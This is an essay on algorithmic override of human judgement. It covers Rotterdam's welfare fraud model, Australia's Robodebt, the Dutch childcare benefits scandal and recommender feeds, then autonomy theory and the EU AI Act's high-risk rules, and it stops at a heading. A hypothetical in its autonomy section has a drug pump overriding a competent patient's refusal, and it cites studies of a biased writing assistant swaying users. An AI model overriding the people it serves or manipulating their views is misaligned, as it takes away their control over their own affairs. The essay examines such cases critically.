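# Preventive governance to protect human autonomy and agency from algorithmic override

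## Automated decisions and how they override people

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about a person or case. Judges use such systems to help decide whom to release before trial, child protection agencies to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies to determine who is eligible for a benefit. Some systems run without anyone looking at the case, while others give their output to an official who makes the final decision. Usage varies on whether the second kind counts as automated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reserves the term for systems with no human in the process and calls the rest "semi-automated". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) also defines automated decision-making by the absence of human intervention. A wider sense that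 covers both kinds is more useful here, because some of the best-known scandals involved an official somewhere in the process.

Governments adopt these systems to cut costs and to treat like cases alike. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) cites evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do. But he also lists systems in policing, education and welfare with high error rates and marked biases. He also worries that software, however accurate, applies its rule even to a case its designers never imagined, where an official might notice that the rule does not fit.

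### From data to citizen: a welfare fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Unusually, the city gave journalists the model and its code. Their findings appear in Braun, Constantaras and colleagues' *Suspicion Machines Methodology* and in a companion article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

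The process began with the records of 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. The model used 315 variables for each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and the length of their last romantic relationship. Of these variables, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. The software recorded general comments from caseworkers as 1 if there was any comment and 0 if the field was blank, so praise and criticism counted the same.

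The training process used these records to build 500 decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree corrected errors left by the ones before it. Adding up their results gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1. A high score meant that someone resembled people investigators had caught before, which was not evidence that the person had done anything wrong.

Officials then ranked all recipients by score, treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. They also carried out random and category-based checks. Recipients could face a request for bank statements, or a home visit in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, repayment demands and sometimes the loss of the benefit altogether. According to another Pulitzer Center article,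 outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than picking names at random.

Under European law, the provider of a system is the body that develops it or places it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it under its own authority. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. If these terms are applied to Rotterdam in hindsight, the provider was the consulting firm Accenture, which built the first model, the deployer was the city, and the decision subject was the welfare recipient. The city became both provider and deployer in 2018, when it took over development. The distinction matters because the body responsible for using a model may not be the one that understands it. A deployer may meet recipients every day without understanding the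 model, which was built by a provider that may never meet them. Rotterdam still had gaps in its understanding after it took on both roles. Half the people in the training data had a 0 for native language, and when journalists asked what the 0 meant, the city's director of income replied that the city did not know.

### Algorithmic override and its three forms

Rotterdam's investigators still read the bank statements and drew conclusions from them. But when the ranking picked someone out, such as a mother of two, no official had to judge beforehand whether she looked suspicious. Algorithmic override occurs when a system's output displaces a person's judgement, in law or in practice. The term is a working label, not a settled legal one. The displaced judgement may be an official's or a citizen's, and it may have been poor, so calling something an override does not condemn it. Override takes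 three forms.

In replacement, the system's output becomes the decision and nobody judges the case. Voluntary delegation can look the same from outside. Someone who lets software rebalance a pension fund has also stopped making each decision, but that person chose the arrangement and can end it. An agency that automates its claims has delegated voluntarily too, but its claimants have not. So it matters who handed the judgement over and whether they can take it back.

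In deference, a person keeps the formal power to decide and signs the result, but follows the system. With ordinary advice, the recipient can examine the grounds and has the time and authority to depart from it. A doctor who reads a colleague's second opinion and agrees with it has lost no autonomy. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish deference from advice, because people may agree just as often when they weigh good advice as when they defer. There is reason to expect deference even where the rules forbid it, because people tend to follow a system's output when they have reason to doubt it (automation bias), and Green concludes that most of the research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably.

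Shaping happens before people judge, when a system selects or orders what they see, and they then judge that material freely. People facing ordinary persuasion can usually tell that someone wants to convince them, and can answer back or look for the opposing case, whereas people whose material has been filtered by a system often do not know what is missing. The boundary is hard to draw because newspaper editors and librarians also select material, and the word "override" would be meaningless if it covered every selection. It is sensible to count selection as override only when it largely settles the judgement and the person can neither see nor change the basis for the selection.

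One system can involve more than one form of override. In Rotterdam, the ranking replaced the judgement about whom to suspect. It also shaped the investigators' work, because they opened each file knowing its subject was already a suspect.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest large case of replacement. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid social security benefits. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the public inquiry, described its method in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), whose overview the Tasmanian Times reprinted.

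Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records did not match. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details. Robodebt instead asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient did not answer, or simply confirmed the total, the software treated the tax record as sufficient and averaged the reported pay, so that P earned from an employer over n fortnights became an income of P/n in every fortnight. Wherever P/n exceeded what the recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

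However, the law tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads that pay over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and truthfully declared nothing. To disprove the resulting debt, recipients had to produce payslips from as long as five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months.

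From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in that phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

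Taking officials out of the process explains the scheme's scale and why so many absurd debts went out without anyone stopping them, but it does not explain why the scheme was unlawful. People chose the unlawful rule, and the social services department's in-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. An official who applied averaging faithfully by hand would have produced the same false debts. Staff also ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data in 2015, before the online platform existed.

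### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of inaccuracy. Amnesty International used government documents and an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority to reconstruct how the model worked. It was partly self-learning. It used citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended the benefit and opened an investigation. The official using the system could not see what information had produced the score.

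Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud. A missing signature could lead to a demand to pay a large sum at once. The government pledged at least €30,000 to each family, then resigned over the affair in January 2021, as DutchNews reported in *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021).

The case is usually cited as an example of officials deferring to the scores. The best reason to read it that way is that the grounds for the scores were hidden, and an official who cannot see why a score is high has nothing to weigh against it. But this is evidence of how the authorities arranged the work, not of whether officials believed the scores or followed them despite doubts. Suspending benefits when someone was selected also looks closer to replacement than to deference.

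A larger difficulty is that the extent of the model's role is unclear, according to Braun and colleagues. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary committee of inquiry, blamed all three branches of government. Lawmakers had removed the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, budget rules rewarded agencies for finding more fraud, and administrative courts ignored the results. The committee did find that unsubstantiated risk scores made the damage worse. But removing the software would have left the harsh repayment rules and the courts' indifference in place.

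### A recommender feed

Shaping has no comparable scandal, but an everyday example can illustrate it. A social media app ranks thousands of available posts by how likely a user is to respond to them, and displays a few dozen. Someone undecided about a local planning dispute reads those posts and reaches a conclusion. They made up their own mind, but the ranking determined which arguments they saw. The ranking may also change what they want to see. Chan and colleagues note that a predictive system can, depending on its training, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

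The feed fits the definition less well than Robodebt does. It involves no official and no formal decision about the user, who opened the app voluntarily and may well read other things. A single ranking rarely determines what anyone believes. If a feed displaces judgement, it does so gradually over months, which is much harder to demonstrate than a wrong debt.

### Preventing harm and repairing it

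A preventive (ex ante) measure is a duty to do something before a system is used. An after-the-fact (ex post) measure is a remedy for harm that has already occurred, such as an appeal, a refund or damages. Most legal systems rely on both. Robodebt is a good test of ex post measures because Australia had many of them.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of Robodebt debts, finding that income averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case. It took a second lawsuit, in November 2019, to obtain a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

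The Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths came after that point.

The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* gives slightly different totals and puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. Compensation took longer. A first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share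 that money. By then, nearly ten years had passed since the online launch, and some of the people affected had taken their own lives.

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications that needed investigation, and tried to find its faults before deciding whether to adopt it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. Developers limited the model to 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. An early version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, so they adjusted the weights in the training data until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, each of which a caseworker also reviewed. The model flagged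 more people than intended, did no better than the caseworkers, and was now biased against Dutch nationals and women. The responsible alderman stopped the pilot in November 2023.

The experiment cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants, which is very little compared with the cost of Robodebt. It also exposed two weaknesses of prevention. First, tests on past data had missed a bias that appeared only with live applications. Second, blocking a system protects people only to the extent that its replacement is better, and the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

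Prevention can also fail because officials evade it. The 2014 legal warning about averaging was a timely preventive check, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that such proposals include any legal advice, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. Even so, the case for acting early is stronger for software than for individual officials, because an official's mistake affects only that official's cases, while a faulty rule in Robodebt reached 20,000 people a week long before any court had ruled on it.

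### The European rules and the wider set of measures

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most prominent preventive law in this field. It bans some uses of AI and places its main duties on high-risk systems, which it identifies by their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027, as Naranjo and Day (2026) reported in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, a critical account for the campaign group Liberties.

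The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data in the EU. Its Article 22 restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". This wording fits cases where a system replaces human judgment much more easily than cases where people defer to a system or a system shapes their choices.

Beyond these two laws, governments and scholars have developed or proposed a range of measures against override:

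- Human oversight gives someone the task of watching a system in use, with the power to stop it or reverse its results.
- Rights to a human decision and to contestation let decision subjects insist that a person decide, or challenge the outcome before someone who can change it. Contestation comes after a decision, but the deployer has to set up the route beforehand.
- Justification and prior approval require a deployer to show that a system is suitable before using it, often through an impact assessment, a written study of how it may affect people's rights and interests.
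- Reserved decisions are matters that the law leaves to people however well a machine performs.
- Bans on manipulation, and limits on designs that foster dependence, deal with systems that work on people's choices directly.
- Democratic control gives elected bodies and affected groups a say in whether to automate. Amsterdam's councillors learned of the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to start.
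- Protection of epistemic diversity aims to preserve variety in the sources, methods and viewpoints from which a society forms its beliefs, which a few widely used ranking systems could narrow.

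## Autonomy and agency, and why override can wrong someone

People who want legal limits on algorithmic override usually appeal to autonomy as well as to bad results, which better software could fix. But policy documents use "autonomy" to mean different things, as Prunkl (2022) points out in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*. The European Commission's expert group on AI took respect for autonomy to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while in other guidelines autonomy meant control over machines or human decision-making power. These aims need different laws, since a rule against manipulating voters online would not help a passenger who wants to take the wheel of a driverless car.

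### Authenticity and agency

Prunkl defines autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-governance, that is, to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense their own. Autonomy has two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that the person's beliefs and values are their own rather than the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires meaningful options and choices that make a practical difference to their life.

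A person can keep one part and lose the other. A Robodebt recipient who knew she had declared her earnings correctly had an authentic belief, but without five-year-old payslips she had little power to make anyone act on it. The reverse case is harder to notice. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Participants could write whatever they liked, but their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the assistant. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30 percent when it contradicted that view.

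Their agency was intact, but it is less clear that they had lost authenticity, since people pick up opinions from all sorts of sources. Under a test proposed by the philosopher John Christman, a value is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection, including reflection on how they came to hold it. Prunkl concludes from this that regulators cannot tell whether a system is manipulative just by watching how people behave. Someone has to ask users whether they endorse their choices after thinking them over.

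The test can fail for people who have adjusted their wishes to what is available. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, give the example of an employee whose boss keeps promoting others, and who comes to think that management jobs are not very attractive anyway. She might well endorse that preference on reflection. A recommender that narrows what people see could produce the same contentment, and asking them whether they endorse their preferences might not reveal the problem.

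### Living at someone else's discretion

Rubel and colleagues therefore look beyond psychology. They contrast Christman's view with Marina Oshana's, which holds that autonomy depends on a person's actual power over their life. Oshana imagines a wife who has thought carefully about her marriage and finds it wholly gratifying, although she has no say in major decisions and has never acquired the skills that would let her leave. Christman's test counts her as autonomous, but Oshana disagrees because someone else controls how she lives. Oshana also imagines a successful, independent professional who longs to defer to a controlling partner and feels alienated from her life. Oshana considers this woman autonomous, but Christman does not.

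Rubel and colleagues do not choose between the two. They treat authenticity as good evidence of autonomy, but also require "substantive independence", which includes having a range of attractive options and being free from other people's arbitrary power. The concern with arbitrary power comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. A person is dominated when someone else could interfere in their life at will, even if no one ever does. Rubel and colleagues' book describes freedom as undominated self-government, which requires both the capacity to run one's own life and protection from anyone who could take it over. On this view, a welfare recipient whose payments arrive every month may still be unfree if the agency could stop them at any time because of a score that nobody has to explain.

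Their main example is police stops in New York, which involved no algorithm. From 2004 to 2012, officers stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times. They found no weapon in 98.5 percent of frisks, and Black people made up 52 percent of those stopped but 23 percent of the city's population. Officers often justified a stop afterwards by ticking a box such as "furtive movements". A single stop might take a few minutes, but residents lived knowing that it could happen again whenever an officer chose.

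*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) extends the relational view by arguing that respect from other people is part of being autonomous, as well as a help in becoming so. If that is right, an institution that treats a competent adult as incapable of deciding reduces her autonomy even if its decision turns out well. But a concept this broad can count almost any social disadvantage as a loss of autonomy, and it allows a philosopher to tell a contented person that she does not govern her own life. Still, few people now defend the older picture of a self-sufficient individual. Rubel and colleagues accept the feminist criticism that it ignored care and dependence, and say that any plausible account must now be relational.

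### Whose claim it is

Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives criminal risk scores as an example of two losses of autonomy. Judges may feel pressure to conform to the score, and the court assesses defendants partly by how people with similar profiles behaved. Both are real losses, but they differ in moral weight.

A judge's discretion in sentencing concerns the defendant's liberty rather than the judge's own. A patient may refuse an operation for a bad reason or no reason because the body and the life are hers, but a judge who sentenced someone that way would be abusing the office. Legislatures give judges and caseworkers discretion because general rules fit some cases badly and someone has to notice. If discretion stops serving that purpose, a legislature can narrow it without wronging the official. Sentencing guidelines may therefore be good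 or bad policy, but they do not violate a judge's right to self-government.

Professionals have some claims of their own. It is unfair to blame them for results they had no power to change, and they have an interest in using the skills they spent years acquiring. Employers should take these claims seriously, but they are claims about decent work and don't give anyone a right to decide other people's cases.

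Citizens also have a collective claim to decide which rules govern them. When Australian officials built income averaging into software, they replaced a test that parliament had enacted with one it had not. This would have wronged voters even if every debt had been correct, and arguments about the legitimacy of government by algorithm start from this kind of wrong.

These claims can conflict. Tighter limits on police discretion would have made New Yorkers freer, and a campaign to protect "human judgement" in general could easily have ended up defending the officers.

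### The argument and its weak points

The case against override can be set out in four steps:

1. People have a claim to act on their own reasons in their own affairs, and to receive reasons when others decide about them.
2. Override defeats one or both of these claims.
3. A better outcome does not cancel them.
4. So accuracy alone cannot justify override.

The first half of step 1 is close to what most people mean by autonomy, but the second half needs more defence. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defends it by appealing to planning. People study for a degree or drive carefully partly to influence later decisions about jobs and insurance, and they cannot do that if they cannot find out what those decisions depend on. Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its results, or how changing those causes would change the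 results. Rubel and colleagues add that people have an interest in understanding their situation even when they can do nothing about it. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge "duties of consideration", which the use of automated systems sometimes violates.

A common objection is that humans are opaque too. Vaassen cites Zerilli and colleagues, who point out that we rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. But a rejected candidate can act on a reason such as "Your references were unconvincing" without that knowledge, and it is fair to ask for the same level of detail from software. Vaassen accepts that a secretive committee would wrong applicants in the same way, so the claim does not depend on a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) go further in *Algorithmic and human decision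 making*, arguing that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. The New York forms suggest a different worry, that the reasons officials give can be empty. If people have a claim to true reasons, many human decisions fail to meet it.

Step 2 is too strong as it stands. Suppose a tax office uses software to calculate what someone owes from correct pay records, and sends her the calculation line by line. The software replaces a clerk's judgement, but this override defeats neither claim, because the taxpayer never had a claim to set her own tax and she can see why she owes that amount.

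Human domination creates a second problem for this step. If an officer was already ignoring what people told him, replacing him with software takes nothing away from them, and a published rule might leave them less exposed to his whims. That is a good reason to prefer the software, but either arrangement can wrong people by denying them what they are owed. Software can also concentrate arbitrary power, because whoever sets the threshold can change it for everyone at once.

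Many tools make people more autonomous. Navigation software, for example, lets a nervous driver visit places she would otherwise avoid. But she chose to use it and can stop, unlike the people an agency scores. Step 2 is therefore better stated as a condition: override wrongs someone when the matter was theirs to decide, or when it leaves them without true reasons for a decision that matters to their life.

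Step 3 faces the most serious objection, which is that accuracy also matters to autonomy. Suppose loan officers wrongly turn down 100 of every 1,000 sound applicants, and a system wrongly turns down 60. With the system, 40 more people get to start a business or buy a house. Anyone who prefers the officers for the sake of autonomy has to justify that choice to those 40 people. The legal scholar Aziz Huq's case against a right to a human decision rests on a related point about the quality of machine decisions. People who think that only consequences matter will reject the step outright, and Rubel and colleagues admit that they assume the value of autonomy without trying to prove it to such critics.

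The best reply is that a claim can be outweighed without being cancelled. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to help at a car crash has done the right thing and still owes the friend an explanation. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat respect for autonomy as a duty of this kind, which gives way only to weightier duties. They note that its weight varies with what is at stake, so restrictions on religion are grave, while having to stop at a red light hardly counts. The 40 borrowers therefore count in favour of the system, but their gain does not excuse the bank from giving reasons to the 60 it still wrongly refuses, particularly if it could give them reasons and keep most of the accuracy.

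Accuracy may be enough to justify an override when little is at stake for the person, or when there is also a strong duty to protect others. Accuracy alone does not replace a person's consent in her own affairs, or an explanation when someone else decides.

### A loan system and a medicine dispenser

A bank may have a system that predicts defaults better than any loan officer could. The money is the bank's, so applicants have no claim to make the decision themselves. The officer has no claim to keep making it either. But applicants can demand an explanation of what counted against them.

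Vaassen uses a similar case to show that this demand holds even when everything else goes well. All applicants for government jobs fill in a questionnaire, and an algorithm called GOV-1, the most reliable selector available, picks the successful ones. Even if GOV-1 is free of bias and a second system checks its results, an applicant who cannot find out what it responds to still has no idea how to prepare for a career in government. Response-ability.tech describes a real example from the Finnish bank OP, where automated decision-making was the first step in granting a loan. When a customer named Jani phoned to ask for an explanation, the employee could only read from a script that "the machine makes an overall assessment using data".

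On this argument, the bank may automate its decisions as long as it tells applicants which factors mattered. The choice is harder when the explainable system is less accurate and so turns down a larger number of creditworthy applicants, because the argument gives no way to weigh accuracy against explainability. It seems reasonable to give up more accuracy for an explainable decision on a mortgage than on a store card, because a refused mortgage can upset years of planning. If the bank also owes applicants consideration in Behrends and colleagues' sense, even an accurate explanation of a score may fall short when the system could not take in an important fact about the applicant.

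To illustrate the other claim, suppose a competent patient wears a pump that delivers a drug on a schedule. She understands the risk of missing a dose and presses the button to refuse one. The pump delivers it anyway, having correctly predicted that it will make her healthier. Neither a full explanation nor a more accurate prediction would help, because the decision was hers. Prunkl calls well-intentioned infringements of this sort paternalism, and in 2022 considered fully paternalistic AI mostly a matter for the future.

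Small changes to the case alter the verdict. If the patient had an infectious disease and the drug stopped her passing it on, the duty to protect others might outweigh her refusal, although she would still be owed the least intrusive treatment that worked. If she had asked the pump last month to ignore any refusal she made during a panic attack, it would be enforcing one of her own decisions against another. The verdict would then depend on which decision she would stand by on reflection, which the pump cannot ask her.

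### The professional who defers

Buijsman and colleagues write about people who use decision aids at work, such as doctors, auditors and judges. They introduce domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill. This capacity requires competence in that area and values about the work that are authentically one's own. A doctor might lose some autonomy in diagnosis and remain fully autonomous everywhere else.

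The first threat is that AI systems rarely show when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient is not holding their breath during an MRI scan, and knows that the image will be inaccurate. A pilot has warning lights and a memorised procedure for each. Someone using a typical AI system gets an answer and perhaps a confidence rating, which can be high even when a tiny change to the input has made the answer badly wrong. Users therefore have no good way to tell when to question the system, and some trust it too much while others trust it too little.

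Skills can also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided as they relied more on AI. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than similarly experienced colleagues. Students who used an AI tool to review each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once it was taken away, though the study was too short to show a lasting loss of skill.

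The third threat is that a system changes its user's outlook without the user noticing. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI made more errors than those without help, and continued to do so after the AI was removed. Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use could gradually alter a professional's values. This is the weakest part of their case, because the participants did only one further task and a mistaken habit in reading images is not obviously a change in values. The experiment on opinions about social media comes closer to showing such a change, but it did not involve professional work.

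Buijsman and colleagues do not think every loss of this kind matters. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, and few regret it. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may be able to build far more with an assistant. But they regard a loss of judgement, or of control over one's values, as much more serious. Professionals' discretion exists for the sake of other people, which is a further reason to worry about the loss of judgement in particular. A doctor who can no longer tell when a diagnosis is wrong puts her patients at risk, whether or not her own autonomy has suffered.

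NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted, shows how the doctor's loss and the patient's can be connected. It searches the patient's whole history of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, but does not process the patient's explanation. A doctor could listen to the explanation and believe it, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licence or face prosecution. A doctor might therefore refuse the drug while fully aware that the score is misleading. The patient has then explained herself to someone who has the formal power to prescribe but good reason not to. Automation bias would not explain this refusal, and training the doctor to think more critically would not prevent it.

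Buijsman and colleagues would divide the work between people and software differently where possible. They see the greatest danger in asking a person to correct a machine that is doing the same task, because failures are hard to spot and attention drifts when failures are rare. In a study by Candelon and colleagues (2023), consultants did 23 percent worse at problem-solving when a language model wrote the first draft. Today's models write much better drafts, but fewer errors may make it harder to stay alert for the remaining ones. Where people and software must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest warnings when a case looks unlike the training data, and regular practice without the system. They acknowledge there is little evidence yet on whether either works.

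Their most promising example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. Dembrower and colleagues tested a single radiologist and an AI system working independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged signs of cancer. This found more cancers and saved a good deal of time, and the radiologists still read whole scans themselves. The software could still send a woman for tests when the radiologist saw nothing wrong, which is a form of override. This seems to wrong no one, as long as she can find out why she has been called back and can decline.

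## How the EU AI Act selects and regulates high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats "high-risk" as a legal category, and a system falls into it because of what its provider intends it to do. Classification does not require evidence that the system has caused harm or a measurement of how often it makes mistakes. A CV ranker is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, even if it treats every applicant fairly. Harmful systems fall outside the category if the Act does not list their purpose. The provider and deployer of a high-risk system have to meet certain duties, many of them before anyone uses it. A high-risk use may still be unlawful, since other laws may forbid something that the Act permits.

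The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to the category. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing an initial February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026), and accepted comments until 23 July. The Commission's target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, but it does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act will probably use it as a starting point.

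### The two routes in Article 6

Article 6(1) covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under this provision if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Software that helps surgeons operate a robot is a typical case.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed this route. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not have a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product. The amendment also removed machinery from the full high-risk regime. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and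 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

Article 6(2) covers the specific uses listed exhaustively in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of the decisions that raise worries about algorithmic override, such as hiring, exam marking, credit and asylum, enter the high-risk category this way.

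Both routes apply only to software that qualifies as an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's income averaging was a rule of that kind, so the scheme would probably fall outside the Act. A legislature that wanted to prevent another Robodebt would need a rule that covers automated decisions in general.

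### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can take an Annex III system out of the category if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The preamble's example is software that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
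- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating an application.

The Act exempts such systems on the grounds that they do not materially influence the decision, and the European Commission interprets all four conditions for exemption narrowly. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task, and a recommendation about a particular case does not count as preparatory. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that tells a benefits caseworker how old an applicant is can be exempt, but one that answers the caseworker's legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk, although the caseworker makes the final decision in both cases.

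No system that profiles people can qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely performance at work. Predicting what people will do counts as profiling, but sorting them by age or height does not necessarily count. This exclusion leaves providers little reason to describe a scoring system as a mere aid, because a score about a person is nearly always an evaluation of that person.

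The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask to see the written reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Why adding a human changes nothing

According to the Commission's draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", even when a person makes the final decision, because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also cite that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

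This differs in an important way from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only "solely" automated decisions. It also fits Green's evidence that human oversight is weak. If a caseworker's signature were enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, one of the weakest safeguards would exempt the system from all the others.

The draft is less consistent about the exemption. The Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. But a summary can omit a crucial symptom, and a caseworker in a hurry may never open the original report. This is a plausible case of shaping, and the safeguard against it is the kind of human check that the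 Commission refuses to count elsewhere.

### Three systems put through the test

A CV ranker might compare applications with a job description and show recruiters its top five. Recruitment is an Annex III use, and the Commission gives almost exactly this system as an example of a high-risk one, even though recruiters can depart from the ranking. The system does not qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification because it scores people and predicts how well they fit a job, which is profiling. Selling its document reader, matcher and sorter separately would not make it exempt, since the Commission assesses components that jointly influence a decision as a single system. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard format could be exempt.

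A welfare fraud score like Rotterdam's is also high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission includes software that flags applications for a human investigator, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It also includes checks after a first decision, which covers Rotterdam's scoring of people who were already receiving benefits. A similar score that picked taxpayers for an audit might well not be high-risk, even though a large bill sent by mistake would do a family much the same harm. The draft excludes tax relief from the list of essential benefits, and the Act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the law enforcement area.

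Chatbots are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks a general assistant every evening whether to leave their job, how to answer their sister and whether their marriage is worth saving. None of the Act's eight high-risk areas covers life advice, so a chatbot built only to give it would normally not be high-risk. Emotion recognition is an exception, but the Act defines it by its use of biometric data. A chatbot could therefore be high-risk if it infers sadness from a user's voice or typing rhythm, but not if it relies on the words alone.

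A general assistant might still count as high-risk because of its other uses. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The assistant could therefore be high-risk because an employer might use it to rank CVs, rather than because thousands of people consult it about their marriages. In its discussion of credit scoring, the Commission adds that a system with several purposes needs to be assessed only for the high-risk one. If the same applied here, the provider would have to test how the assistant treats job applicants but could ignore how it affects people who ask it for marriage advice.

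### What providers and deployers must do

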